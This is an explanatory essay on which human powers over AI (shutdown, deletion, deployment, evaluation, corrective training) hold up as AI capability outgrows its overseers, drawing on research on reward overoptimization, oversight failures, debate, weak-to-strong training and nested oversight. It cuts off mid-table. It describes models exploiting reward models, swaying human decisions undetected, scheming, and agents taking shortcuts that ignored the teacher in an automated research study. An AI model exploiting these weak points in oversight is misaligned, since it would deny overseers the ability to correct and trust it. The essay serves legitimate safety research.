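# Which Human Powers over AI Survive a Widening Capability Gap

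## What each power asks of the person who uses it

People can keep an AI system in check by shutting it down, rationing the computers it runs on, deleting it, deciding who may use it, grading its work, or training it to behave differently. These powers require very different things of the person who uses them. Suppose a model writes a long mathematical proof that its operator cannot follow. The operator can still shut the model down, but the operator's grade for the proof would give almost no information about whether the argument holds.

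The capability gap is how far an AI system exceeds its overseers at the tasks that matter. A bounded gap eventually stops growing, leaving the system, for example, as far ahead of its overseers as a surgeon is ahead of a hospital manager. An unbounded gap keeps growing. People have long managed experts who know more than they do, but they have no experience managing anything whose lead over them never stops growing.

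A trained model is stored as a set of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough compute (chips and computing time) can run it. Four of the powers therefore work through control of machines, files and permissions. These access powers are shutdown, compute allocation, weight deletion and deployment decisions. The judgement powers are evaluating outputs and writing the corrective training signal, which is the ratings, labels or rewards by which training changes a model's behaviour. They work only as well as the overseer can assess the system.

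### The six powers in practice

A person can shut a system down by stopping the software or cutting power to the machines it runs on. The company hosting the model can do this, and so can the owner of the data centre. A business that rents access can stop only its own use of the model. Stopping one process takes seconds, but stopping a service that runs in many data centres takes longer. The system often still needs repair after it is stopped. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) describes overseers who stop a system and then call in developers able to adapt it, so the person who stops it doesn't have to understand the fault.

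Compute allocation is a gentler tool. An administrator lowers the number of chips a job may use, or a manager refuses to schedule a training run. Changing a software quota takes minutes, but the supply of chips depends on orders that firms place months or years ahead.

Deleting weights means erasing a file, which is quick for any one copy. It takes time to find the backups, the copies on a cloud partner's servers and, for an open-weight model (one whose developer has published the weights), the copies on strangers' computers. Once the last copy is gone, the only way to get the model back is to train it again.

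Deployment decisions determine who may use a model, for what, and with which tools. Executives or a release committee may take days or months to make them. A developer can withdraw a model it hosts about as quickly as it can shut one down, but nobody can reliably withdraw published weights. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) notes that the developer of an open-weight chatbot generally has no oversight of it once other people deploy it, and that those people can bypass its controls by fine-tuning it (training it further).

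People who evaluate outputs have no physical control of this sort to rely on. Users, hired raters, domain experts and auditors read an answer, run the code or check the proof at human speed, which can mean a moment for a wrong date or weeks for a hard theorem. Manheim and Homewood separate two reasons why a reviewer misses a mistake. Further review helps if the reviewer is merely fallible, but not if the reviewer lacks the understanding needed to find that type of failure. A widening capability gap makes the second problem more common, and hiring more reviewers of the same ability does little to solve it.

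Writing the corrective training signal means turning the same assessments into changes in the model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method, raters compare or score a model's answers, and training then shifts the weights towards the kinds of answers they preferred. A rating can take seconds, but the training run that uses it can take days or weeks. Retraining a model requires access to its weights as well as judgement. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, describes three levels of control over a commercial model: the vendor sets its behaviour through training, the organisation that buys it writes prompts and workflows, and the user writes queries. Buyers and users can change the model's recommendations only within the limits set by the vendor's training. Park compared an open-weight model before and after such training and found that the trained version was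 substantially less able to change its recommendation, even when the context gave a legitimate reason to. A hospital that spots a systematic fault in a commercial model can complain or stop using the model, but it usually cannot train the fault away.

### Notice, decide, execute

Using any of these powers takes three steps. Someone has to notice a reason to act, decide to act, and execute the act. The closest published basis for this scheme comes from Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, who argue that an overseer can reliably reduce risk only with four things in place:

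- causal power, an available action that would avert the risk;
- epistemic access, enough knowledge of the situation to see the risk and to know which action would help;
- self-control, the ability to choose that action and follow through;
- fitting intentions, which here means wanting to reduce the risk.

Noticing and much of deciding depend on epistemic access. Self-control and intentions affect deciding and following through, and causal power affects executing. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) makes a coarser distinction between monitoring and intervening, but it too holds that being able to intervene requires the understanding to recognise when action is needed and the control to carry it out.

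The table applies the three steps to the six powers. "Yes" means that someone who doesn't understand the system or its work could get the step right only by luck. The table covers only reasons for using a power that come from what the system is doing. It leaves out pressing a stop button on a whim or for a reason anyone can see, such as a fire in the server room.

| Power | Notice | Decide | Execute |
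|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Yes: is the system doing harm? | Yes: is stopping better than going on? | No: stop the software or cut the power |
| Compute allocation | Yes: what is the system doing with its capacity? | Yes: how much capacity is safe? | No: change a quota |
| Weight deletion | Yes: what could this model do if it ran again? | Yes: is it too dangerous to keep? | No: erase the copies |
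| Deployment decision | Yes: what can the model do, and where does it fail? | Yes: do the benefits justify the risk? | No: grant or withdraw access |
| Evaluating outputs | Yes: which outputs need a closer look? | Yes: what standard should they meet? | Yes: tell a sound answer from a plausible one |
| Corrective training signal | Yes: which behaviour needs changing? | Yes: what should replace it? | Yes: rate the better behaviour higher |

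Access powers, then, require no understanding only at the execute step, which is also the step that proposed kill-switch laws mostly address. Even there, the overseer needs some ordinary knowledge, such as where the backups are, and Sterz and colleagues openly assume that an overseer knows what a stop button is. Execution can also fail for other reasons. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", controls that only seem to make a difference, such as a malfunctioning stop button.

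Manheim and Homewood reach a similar position from risk management. They count shutdown procedures as a form of human control. They list the ability to identify a loss of control among the things that make such control feasible, and slow detection of failures among the ways it breaks down. They also suggest multiplying coverage, detection and remediation to get a rough measure of any supervisory arrangement. A hypothetical shutdown procedure that covers every deployment and always works, but whose operators spot one serious failure in ten, scores 1 × 0.1 × 1, or 0.1. Improving the switch cannot raise that score, because the switch already works every time.

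Overseers can do some of the noticing and deciding in advance by setting a trigger, a condition that calls for a shutdown whenever it occurs. This helps when harm arrives faster than a person can react, but someone still has to know which condition to write down.

The steps can also fall to different people. Gaube and colleagues describe a hospital where a radiologist might correct a single AI-generated report, a system designer might watch for declining performance over many cases and retrain the system, and a compliance officer who reads patient reports might order that retraining. Here the compliance officer decides on a correction that only the designer can carry out.

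### Mixed cases

Several everyday controls take no understanding to apply but do take understanding to set. A rate limit caps how many requests or actions a system may make in an hour. Software enforces the cap regardless of the system's reasoning, and a low cap gives slow human reviewers more time. Choosing the cap is harder because it depends on how much damage the system could do without exceeding it. A cap of a thousand actions an hour may be safe for routine emails but too high for changes to a bank's payment software, where even one could do harm.

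Tool permissions involve different powers depending on when people grant them. A standing rule that a system gets no internet connection is an access power, and it holds whether or not anybody understands what the system would have done online. Approval of individual actions is mostly judgement. AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with some autonomy, often ask the user to approve an action before they take it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes how this blurs the line between user and overseer, and adds that developers can use people's interactions with a system for further training. A click on "approve" may therefore serve as both a permission and a corrective training signal, and both are bad if the user did not understand the request.

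Rolling back to an earlier model takes both access and judgment. An engineer with access only has to point the service at an older set of weights, if the company kept them, but the decision requires some reason to think the older model is better for the purpose. Finding one is often easier than judging the new model, because the older model has a track record and probably a smaller lead over its overseers. Rolling back can also disrupt customers who have come to rely on things only the new model can do.

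Release decisions that rest on test results are the most deceptive case. The final act, granting or refusing permission, is an access power, but if a company's rule is to release whatever passes the tests, the decision can be no better than the tests. According to Manheim and Homewood, checks before deployment go wrong when evaluators fail to anticipate a failure, concentrate on the failures that are easy to test for, or have to start over as models improve. A release committee that relies on such checks may have no good grounds for refusing a release, even though it has full power to do so.

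### Formal and real authority

Economists have terms for that committee's position. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) defines formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. Shareholders, for instance, have formal authority over a company's board but often have limited control over it.

In their model a boss and a subordinate choose one project from several, or none at all. The boss learns what the projects are worth with probability E, the subordinate with probability e, and each can raise that probability by spending effort. An informed boss picks her favourite project, worth B to her. If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes his own favourite and she accepts it, which gives her αB on average. The number α, above 0 and at most 1, measures how well his choice serves her interests. Her expected payoff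 is

u = E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

where g(E) is what the learning costs her. The subordinate's choice prevails with probability (1 − E)·e. Take B = 100, e = 0.9 and α = 0.5, again as invented numbers. A boss who is informed 80 per cent of the time leaves the choice to her subordinate in 18 per cent of cases and expects 89, before costs. Let her be informed only 10 per cent of the time and his choice prevails in 81 per cent of cases, while her payoff drops to 50.5. Her formal authority is the same throughout. She could overrule him every time, and she does not, because picking blindly might land her with something worse. Overload and urgency push her in the same direction, since both leave less time for learning.

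In the AI case, a wider capability gap makes learning harder for the overseer. If the gap is bounded, she may still be able to reach a useful level of E. If it is unbounded, E falls towards zero and her payoff falls towards e·α·B, which depends on the system's competence and on how far its choices happen to suit her. The model always lets her choose "no project", for a known payoff of zero. A shutdown resembles that option, but halting a system that a bank depends on causes losses of unknown size. The model also assumes that α is above zero, which makes it sensible to accept the proposal. An overseer who cannot judge the system has no easy way to check that assumption.

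Park draws directly on this theory to argue that a system can acquire real authority when it proposes the menu of options and frames the trade-offs, even though managers keep the formal sign-off. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) makes a similar point about law and design, that a person who merely rubber-stamps automated outputs provides no meaningful oversight. Formal authority can also weaken. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) argues that once AI has replaced human expertise in a public body, lost skills and sunk costs limit the body's ability to revoke the delegation. The body still has the formal right to switch the system off, but the people who could do the system's work have left.

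### Oversight, control and Article 14

Writers use "oversight" and "control" in conflicting ways. Manheim and Homewood propose to reserve "control" for operational measures that act before or during a system's use, such as programmed limits and shutdown procedures. They use "oversight" for work done after the fact or at the level of policy and governance, which detects failures, remedies them, or creates incentives to avoid future ones. Oversight meant to prevent harm must eventually rely on control, as when an alarm (oversight) flags odd behaviour and an intervention (control) follows. Sterz and colleagues use "oversight" more broadly, to include intervening in a running system.

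This distinction doesn't match the one between access and judgement. Manheim and Homewood class training from human feedback as control because it shapes the model before anyone uses it. They also class shutdown as control. But the training depends on raters who can recognise a good answer, whereas shutdown, once someone has decided on it, does not. So we can't infer from a system being "under control" in their sense how a wider capability gap would affect that control.

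European law uses the broad sense of oversight and puts both groups of powers in one list. The European Commission's *Article 14* page carries the relevant text of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Under paragraph 4, providers must supply high-risk systems in such a way that the people overseeing them can do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor its operation;
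- (b) stay aware of the human tendency to over-rely on its output;
- (c) interpret that output correctly;
- (d) decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Points (a) to (c) concern understanding, and the stop button in point (e) is an access power. Point (d) mixes the two, because anyone can decline to use a system, but overriding a particular output sensibly requires judging that output. The article does not offer the stop button as a substitute for understanding. Paragraph 1 requires that people can *effectively* oversee the system, and on a strict reading, a system that nobody could interpret would fail this requirement however well its stop button worked. The proportionality qualifier allows a less strict reading.

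None of this binds anyone yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the part of the Act that contains Article 14. That part will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems that fall under the product legislation in Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

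## The view that evaluation and corrective training weaken as the gap widens

Evaluation and corrective training both start from a rater's estimate of how good an output is, and that estimate is somewhat wrong. The error does little damage if the rating is only recorded, but training shifts the model towards whatever earned high ratings. An output can earn a high rating by being good or by being the sort of thing the rater overestimates, and training reinforces both. People who expect these powers to weaken argue that a wider capability gap makes the rater's errors larger, so a growing share of what training produces is skill at earning ratings.

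This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Developers usually build a reward model, a second model that predicts which of two answers a rater would prefer, and then train the main model to score well with it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that the system then maximises a model of human judgement instead of the judgement itself. Drawing on an earlier survey, it adds that raters are often inconsistent and non-expert, and that their ratings cover only a small part of the system's behaviour.

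### Random and systematic error

Random mistakes, such as a tired rater skipping a line and marking a good proof down, largely cancel out if a developer collects enough ratings. More ratings don't correct systematic mistakes. If most raters prefer answers that are confident, tidy and full of references, whether or not they are right, the reward model will learn that preference as part of what people want.

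Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give some reason to think random error is the smaller problem. They proved that the real improvement available from M comparisons between answers grows roughly with

√min(log M, K)

where K measures how far training may move the model from its starting point. The same law holds when raters sometimes pick the worse answer, though noisier raters lower the improvement that the proof can guarantee. However, the raters in this model still pick the better answer more often than not. Raters with a systematic preference for what looks right may fail to do even that.

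Under the law, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling on improvement by only about 40 per cent, because the logarithm of the number of comparisons doubles. Training harder without more comparisons does not help either, and Aouad and colleagues advise keeping K close to that logarithm. They tested the law by having a large reward model stand in for the human and label up to 300,000 comparisons, which smaller models then learned from. The law fitted the results closely.

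### A worked example

Suppose a rating is the true value of an output plus an error, that both are normally distributed (they follow the bell curve), and that the error has nothing to do with the true value. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for this case. If an output's rating is above average by some amount, its true value is above average, on average, by

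rating gain × Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error))

Variance is the square of the spread (the standard deviation). If value and error have equal spreads, the fraction is 1/(1 + 1), so half of any rating gain is real. If the errors are three times as spread out as the values, the fraction is 1/(1 + 9), or one tenth, so an answer rated ten points above average would be one point better than average. If the errors are ten times as spread out, less than 1 per cent of the gain is real.

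If a developer picks the highest-rated of 100 answers, a perfect judge would select one about 2.5 units better than average, where a unit is the spread of true value. A judge whose errors have that same spread rates its chosen answer 3.5 units above average, but the real gain is 1.8. The judge with the larger errors gives its chosen answer a higher rating, 7.9 units above average, but the real gain is only 0.8.

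Under these assumptions the real share never reaches zero, so selecting for higher ratings always brings some real improvement. The share settles at a fixed level if the gap is bounded and the spread of errors stops growing, but it falls towards zero if the gap is unbounded and the errors keep spreading. We can't work out from the formula how quickly errors grow with the gap, and the rate surely differs between tasks.

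### When ratings rise and quality falls

Gao and colleagues found something worse than a shrinking share. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters, had it label 100,000 comparisons, and trained smaller reward models on those labels. Then they selected for high scores from the small models, either by training or by generating many answers and keeping the best-scoring one. The gold model's score rose at first and then fell, while the small model's score went on rising. When they kept the best of many answers, the gold score followed

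R = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of a standard measure of distance from the starting model, and α and β depend on the small reward model. It peaks at d = α/2β, and beyond twice that distance the selected answers are worse than the original ones. The researchers chose this formula using selections from up to 1,000 answers, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000.

Independent, normally distributed errors cannot produce that fall, so Gao and colleagues conclude that either the errors had a different distribution or another mechanism caused it.

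The experiment supports the view only indirectly. Because the gold model is right by definition, the experiment measures only the errors that arise when a small model imitates a judge, and any mistakes by the judge would add to them. Gao and colleagues also varied the size of the model under training. A model with 6 billion weights exploited the same small reward model about as much as one with 1.2 billion did, which counts against the idea that a stronger system always takes more advantage of a fixed evaluator. But they compared only two sizes, and their gold model could judge both models' answers equally well, which a human overseer facing a wide gap could not do.

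The result can be worse than in the worked example if the rating errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are far more common than under the bell curve. An extremely high rating then most likely comes from one enormous overestimate, and the answer itself may be mediocre, whereas with normal errors such an answer is usually both good and overrated. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that, with heavy-tailed errors, a model can earn unlimited reward while being no more useful than it was before training, even if the developer uses the usual safeguard of penalising it for moving away from its starting point. If the errors are light-tailed, relaxing that penalty lets real value keep rising.

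The reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured seemed to have light-tailed errors, so this is a warning about future sources of reward. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing error distributions. Normally distributed errors weaken the link between the measure and the goal only slowly, but power-law errors, which are particularly heavy-tailed, can make the two negatively correlated.

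Errors can also depend on quality. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that they are independent and shows that, when value and error are normally distributed, pursuing the rating still improves the true value as long as true value varies more than error does. That guarantee is lost once error varies more. Suppose errors are three times as spread out as values and have a correlation of −0.5 with them, meaning that raters tend to underrate the best work. The real share is then (1 − 1.5)/(1 + 9 − 3), or about −0.07, so selecting for higher ratings makes the outputs slightly worse. A wide gap could plausibly cause this, since raters who cannot follow an unfamiliar but correct proof may mark it down and prefer a flawed one that looks familiar.

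### Too hard, too many, too readily believed

Evaluation can get worse because outputs are too hard to check, there are too many of them, or reviewers stop checking and defer to the system. These problems need different remedies. Hiring more reviewers helps with volume, but it doesn't make outputs easier to check or stop reviewers from deferring.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied deference on questions that were hard for the people answering them. In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They answered alone, then chatted with an AI model and could change their answers. They knew the model was usually but not always right. Its first answers were right on exactly three of each person's four questions.

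Participants working alone were right 55 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. After talking to the model they reached 71 per cent, but the model scored 75 per cent by itself, so they would have done better by copying its answers.

Still, participants moved less towards the model's answer when it was wrong than when it was right. In 72 conversations, someone got the right answer despite the model's initial mistake. In 40 of those, they caught the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. Participants who had first read the model's arguments for both answers did better when the model was wrong, but not overall. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that was consistently wrong or good at deceiving people.

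In the second study, which gave people much more time, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read an AI answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. The AI answers were again 75 per cent accurate. Half the freelancers also received AI-written suggestions about what to look up, but these did not help. That group scored 73 per cent and the other group 74 per cent. In both groups, research made people more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. This also held for those who could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

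Another ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73 per cent, and two of them outscored all 106 people in the main study. Ten people are too few to show that the AI answers did harm, but the result suggests that people relied on the answers in place of some checking they could have done themselves.

Both studies used models from 2023, so they don't show how people treat today's much stronger ones. Recchia and colleagues do cite work that bears on a widening gap. Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed 106 experiments and found that people working with AI typically did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better at the task, and better than either alone when the people were better. In experiments by Khan and colleagues, an AI adviser had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Judges agreed more often with stronger advisers, which made their judgments less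 accurate.

Deferring to a system that is usually right can be sensible for someone who only wants an answer, but it is useless for correcting the system. If a rater approves whatever answer the model already tends to give, her ratings contain no information that could change it.

An AI system no cleverer than its overseers can still write more than they can read, so review can fail even if the capability gap is bounded. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, expect volume to overwhelm human oversight long before AI output becomes too difficult for experts to understand. They examined code changes in public projects from 224 organisations and found that the median regular contributor's output was 183 per cent higher in the three quarters up to June 2026 than in early 2024.

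A second person continued to review about 80 per cent of changes that showed no sign of AI use. The share was usually a little lower for changes that did, but that difference disappeared when the researchers weighted contributors equally. Comments per thousand lines, however, fell to 36 per cent of their early-2024 rate for changes made with AI, and to 46 per cent for the others. With nearly three times as much code, we would expect roughly this drop if reviewers' total attention had hardly grown, though the figures for code and comments come from different groups of changes. At accounts that submit hundreds of changes a quarter, the review rate fell from about 50 per cent to below 30.

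Comments are a crude measure of attention. A reviewer can understand code without writing anything about it, and automated checks may now catch the small faults that people used to point out. Public projects may also differ from the work inside AI companies. But Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, as writing, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

### DeepMind's reliance on human oversight

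All three problems come up in an outside review of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind's safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed that the model could not cause severe harm even if it had aims its developers did not intend. Part of the argument was that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled human saboteurs, so a model under similar oversight would need an exceptional ability to conceal what it was doing. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, raise five objections to that part:

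- DeepMind does not specify who reviews the model's work, who approves its actions, how quickly anyone could intervene or what kill switch there is.
- It asserts that ordinary oversight prevents severe harm by humans but gives no real evidence. In 2012 a faulty software update at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million, without anyone hiding anything.
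- AI systems are unlike employees. They work faster and at greater scale, many copies can share the same fault, and they can produce more than people can review. A model with superhuman coding skill might get past reviewers without much need for concealment.
- Companies have economic reasons to loosen oversight, and people scrutinise a system less as they come to trust it.
- Reviewers over-rely on machines, tire of alerts and run short of time. In DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions without detection 35 to 56 per cent of the time.

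The reviewers add that oversight becomes circular if AI systems help write the software that monitors later AI systems.

These objections show that DeepMind had not supported its premise, but not that its oversight would fail. Knight Capital's loss is evidence that ordinary oversight lets serious mistakes through, but the mistake was human, and we can't infer from it how much worse people would do at overseeing a more capable system. The 35 to 56 per cent figure is more relevant because it concerns AI models and human decisions, although it comes from a test rather than everyday work. The reviewers also had little contact with DeepMind and could not tell whether it had used the safety case in a deployment decision or published it only as research.

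### Comprehension audits

A company could at least try to find out whether its staff's understanding is slipping before it releases anything. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, in which independent experts pick a piece of AI research work and question the people responsible for it, at short notice and for perhaps ninety minutes. The staff may use AI tools to find and display material but not to analyse it or produce answers. No one person has to understand everything, as long as someone can answer questions about each important aspect.

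Staff must thoroughly understand the design of the work, how its software behaves and the process they followed, but need only good familiarity with the findings and the analysis of results. They do not have to explain why a trained model behaves as it does beyond what the field understands, because nobody could currently pass such a test.

An audit ends in a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the staff have fixed the problem. After repeated failures, a team can lose its authority to release anything, and the company may have to withdraw earlier releases. In the terms used earlier, an audit that finds a loss of judgement triggers an access power.

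Auditors would only need to check a random sample of the work. If a fraction f of all work would fail, the chance that n random audits catch at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. A 99 per cent chance takes 17 audits if a quarter of the work would fail, and 90 if 5 per cent would. The calculation assumes that auditors always recognise a failure, which becomes more difficult as the work gets harder.

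No company has tried this. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a first trial of at least 22 audits, which they estimate would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time. They acknowledge that auditors who depend on a company for money or access may be lenient, that staff may cram, and that competition may push companies to weaken the standard. Audits seem best suited to problems of volume and deference, because people who know they may have to explain their work have a reason to read it. Audits can do much less about difficulty. If AI research became too difficult for any human to follow, staff would fail every honest audit, and the company would have to stop the work or lower the standard.

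### Where checking stays easy

The main objection to this view is that checking an answer is often much easier than producing it. Finding the two prime factors of a very large number is hard, but anyone with a computer can multiply them together to check the result. Raters can check some other answers by waiting. If a system predicts rain for tomorrow, they will know by tomorrow evening whether it was right. In cases like these, the rater's error stays small however far ahead the system is, so nearly all of a gain in ratings reflects real improvement.

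This strong objection rules out any claim that all evaluation fails once a system becomes more capable than its overseers. How widely it applies depends on the task.

| Task | What people can check | What they still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting tomorrow's weather | Whether it rained | Very little |
| Proving a theorem | Whether each step follows, if a computer can check the proof | Whether the formal statement is the theorem they wanted |
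| Writing software | Whether it passes the tests | What it does in cases that no test covers |
| Developing a drug | Whether it beats a placebo in a trial | Rare harms and effects that take decades to appear |
| Advising on economic policy | Little until years later | Whether the advice caused the result |

Checking stays easy when success is clearly defined and the result arrives soon and at an acceptable cost. It is hard when a failure is rare or takes years to show, or when an outcome has many causes. Waiting for results doesn't help if the first failure would be a disaster. Checking is not always easier than producing, even in programming. Recchia and colleagues cite work by Sinha and colleagues, who found that language models often struggle to show that a subtly wrong program is wrong, even when they can write a correct one. Human programmers might do better.

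Proposals such as debate, weak-to-strong training and nested oversight aim to use AI to make more tasks checkable. Without such help, some of the tasks that matter most for oversight are among the hardest to check. To decide whether a system is safe to release, an overseer has to judge whether something is absent, such as a hidden aim or a dangerous skill. A test can reveal one, but passing the test doesn't prove there is none. Barrett and colleagues raised this problem with DeepMind's tests, which they judged to be moderate evidence that the model performed poorly on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak evidence that it lacked the abilities that would matter in real use.

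## The view that AI assistance can keep human judgement effective

Raters who work alone fall behind as AI systems improve, but they can get help. An overseer doesn't need to match a system at a task if she can split the task into parts she can judge, have rival AI systems debate it, or pass the job up a chain of models she has reason to trust. Researchers call these methods scalable oversight. Supporters argue that evaluation and corrective training would then depend on the combined ability of the overseer and her AI helpers, which would grow as AI improves.

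Courts already work a little like this. A judge can settle a patent dispute without being able to design either product, because each side hires engineers to find the weak points in the other side's case.

### Debate

In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems defend opposing answers and a weaker judge decides who won. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, describe debate as a way to bring out information the judge might otherwise miss. Developers can also reward the winner in training, so the systems learn to make arguments that withstand rebuttal by an equally able opponent.

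Suppose one system defends a proof of 1,024 lines and another disputes it. The defender states what the first 512 lines establish, and the critic says which half contains the mistake. They repeat this with that half, and after ten rounds the human judge has only one line to check instead of all 1,024.

Debate fails if the critic can't locate the mistake. An argument may have so many steps that an able opponent can tell the conclusion is wrong but not which step is. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Overman and Bayati cite work by Brown-Cohen and colleagues on the conditions under which debate remains reliable despite such arguments. The judge also has to understand the line that debate narrows the question to, and a single line of advanced mathematics may still use ideas she has never learned.

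Experiments give debate some support. Khan and colleagues found that judges became less accurate as a single AI adviser got stronger, but that debates between more persuasive models led judges to more truthful answers. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, reading arguments for both answers brought no overall gain, but one model wrote both sets of arguments, so this was not really a debate between competing models.

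### Splitting the task

Suppose a person has to judge a 400-page safety report that an AI system wrote. She asks AI assistants whether the statistics in chapter 3 are right, and whether the tests in chapter 7 cover the failures that chapter 2 describes. Each question is small enough that she can check the answer, and she combines the answers into a verdict.

Two proposals from 2018 repeat this step to handle harder tasks. In iterated amplification, developers train a new assistant to imitate the person and her assistants working together. They then give her several copies of the new assistant and train the next one to imitate the enlarged team. In recursive reward modelling, the assistants help her rate outputs, developers use those ratings to train a stronger system, and that system helps her rate outputs she couldn't rate before.

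Combining the replies may be the hardest part. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, point out that separate pieces of evidence can contain the same mistake. Suppose five assistants each look for a hidden flaw, and each would miss it 10 per cent of the time. All five would miss it once in 100,000 cases if their mistakes were independent, but once in ten if they had the same blind spot. Copies of one model share their weights and training data, and human researchers share biases too, so independence is a poor assumption. Bowkis and colleagues say that neither debate nor recursive reward modelling has a good way to deal with shared mistakes.

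### Weak-to-strong training

Researchers who study weak-to-strong training ask whether a strong system can learn to do a task correctly from a weak rater's flawed labels, rather than trying to improve the rater. In their experiments, a small model stands in for the human and a larger one for the system that outperforms her. The researchers train the large model on the small model's labels, some of which are wrong. Burns and colleagues showed in 2023 that the large model can end up more accurate than the small one.

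The usual score is the performance gap recovered:

(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the accuracy the student would reach if it were trained on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time and the ceiling is 80 per cent, a student that reaches 75 per cent has recovered 15 of the 20 points, or 0.75 of the gap.

This can work because the large model already has relevant knowledge from its original training, and the labels only have to draw it out. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) gives a mathematical model of the process, in which the student learns one task from a specialised teacher and keeps its earlier knowledge of other tasks, which the teacher lacks. It also cites a warning from the 2023 work that developers have to stop training early, or the student will learn the teacher's mistakes too. This matters most when the rater's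 mistakes are systematic.

By April 2026, researchers in an Anthropic programme had AI agents searching for better methods. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, paired a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher with a 4-billion-parameter student on the task of predicting which of two chat answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered 0.23 of the performance gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, 800 hours in total, and recovered 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

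The methods did not always work elsewhere. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best one recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics but only 0.47 on code. The second best recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse. Wen and colleagues also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, and gained half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect their simple way of scoring answers was the cause.

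The agents could also submit as many predictions as they liked to a server that held the correct labels and returned a score. A real overseer who can't judge a system's work would have no such server, so she couldn't choose her training method this way. Some agents found shortcuts to the right answers that ignored the teacher. The researchers were able to detect and disqualify those entries only because they understood the tasks.

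### A chain of trusted models

Nested oversight is the most ambitious of these proposals because it could, in principle, cover a gap of any size. Bowkis and colleagues describe a version of the plan before criticising it. Developers begin with a model that they have good reason to believe is not scheming, meaning that it isn't covertly pursuing its own aim. Copies of that model work with human researchers to align a slightly stronger model and gather evidence that it isn't scheming either. If the evidence is good enough, the developers deploy the stronger model and use it to help align its successor. People do less of the work at each stage. The gap between people and the newest model may become enormous, but the gap between each model and the one it helps oversee stays small.

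Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how often such a chain would hold. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and an opponent, had language models play both roles, and gave each model a separate Elo rating for each role. Elo ratings come from chess and turn a difference in points into a chance of winning:

overseer's chance = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating)/400))

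When the ratings are equal, each side wins 50 per cent of the time. An overseer rated 400 points lower wins 1/(1 + 10) of the time, or about 9 per cent.

For general ability they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. They then proposed that skill at a particular game depends on general ability in a line with two plateaus. Below a threshold g₁ a model is too weak to play sensibly, and small improvements don't help. Between g₁ and a higher threshold g₂, its game rating is

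E₁ + α(g − g₁)

where E₁ is the rating on the lower plateau, g is general ability and α is how many game points each general point adds. Above g₂ the model has nothing left to learn, as with two perfect players of noughts and crosses, who always draw. Engels and colleagues checked this on a simple counting game by having models write programs to play it. They found both plateaus and the rise between them, although some of the weaker models didn't fit well.

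If an opponent reaches the upper plateau, where further ability no longer helps it in the game, the capability gap can keep growing without worsening the overseer's position in that game. However, Engels and colleagues assumed in their forecasts for nested oversight that neither side reaches this plateau.

They then studied four games that resemble oversight more closely. The last column of the table gives the predicted chance that every step of a chain succeeds when the final system is 400 points above the first overseer, using the best number of steps for each game.

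| Game | What the overseer does | What greater general ability does | Chain success at 400 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decides which of two AI debaters is right | Improves judges but not debaters | 51.7% |
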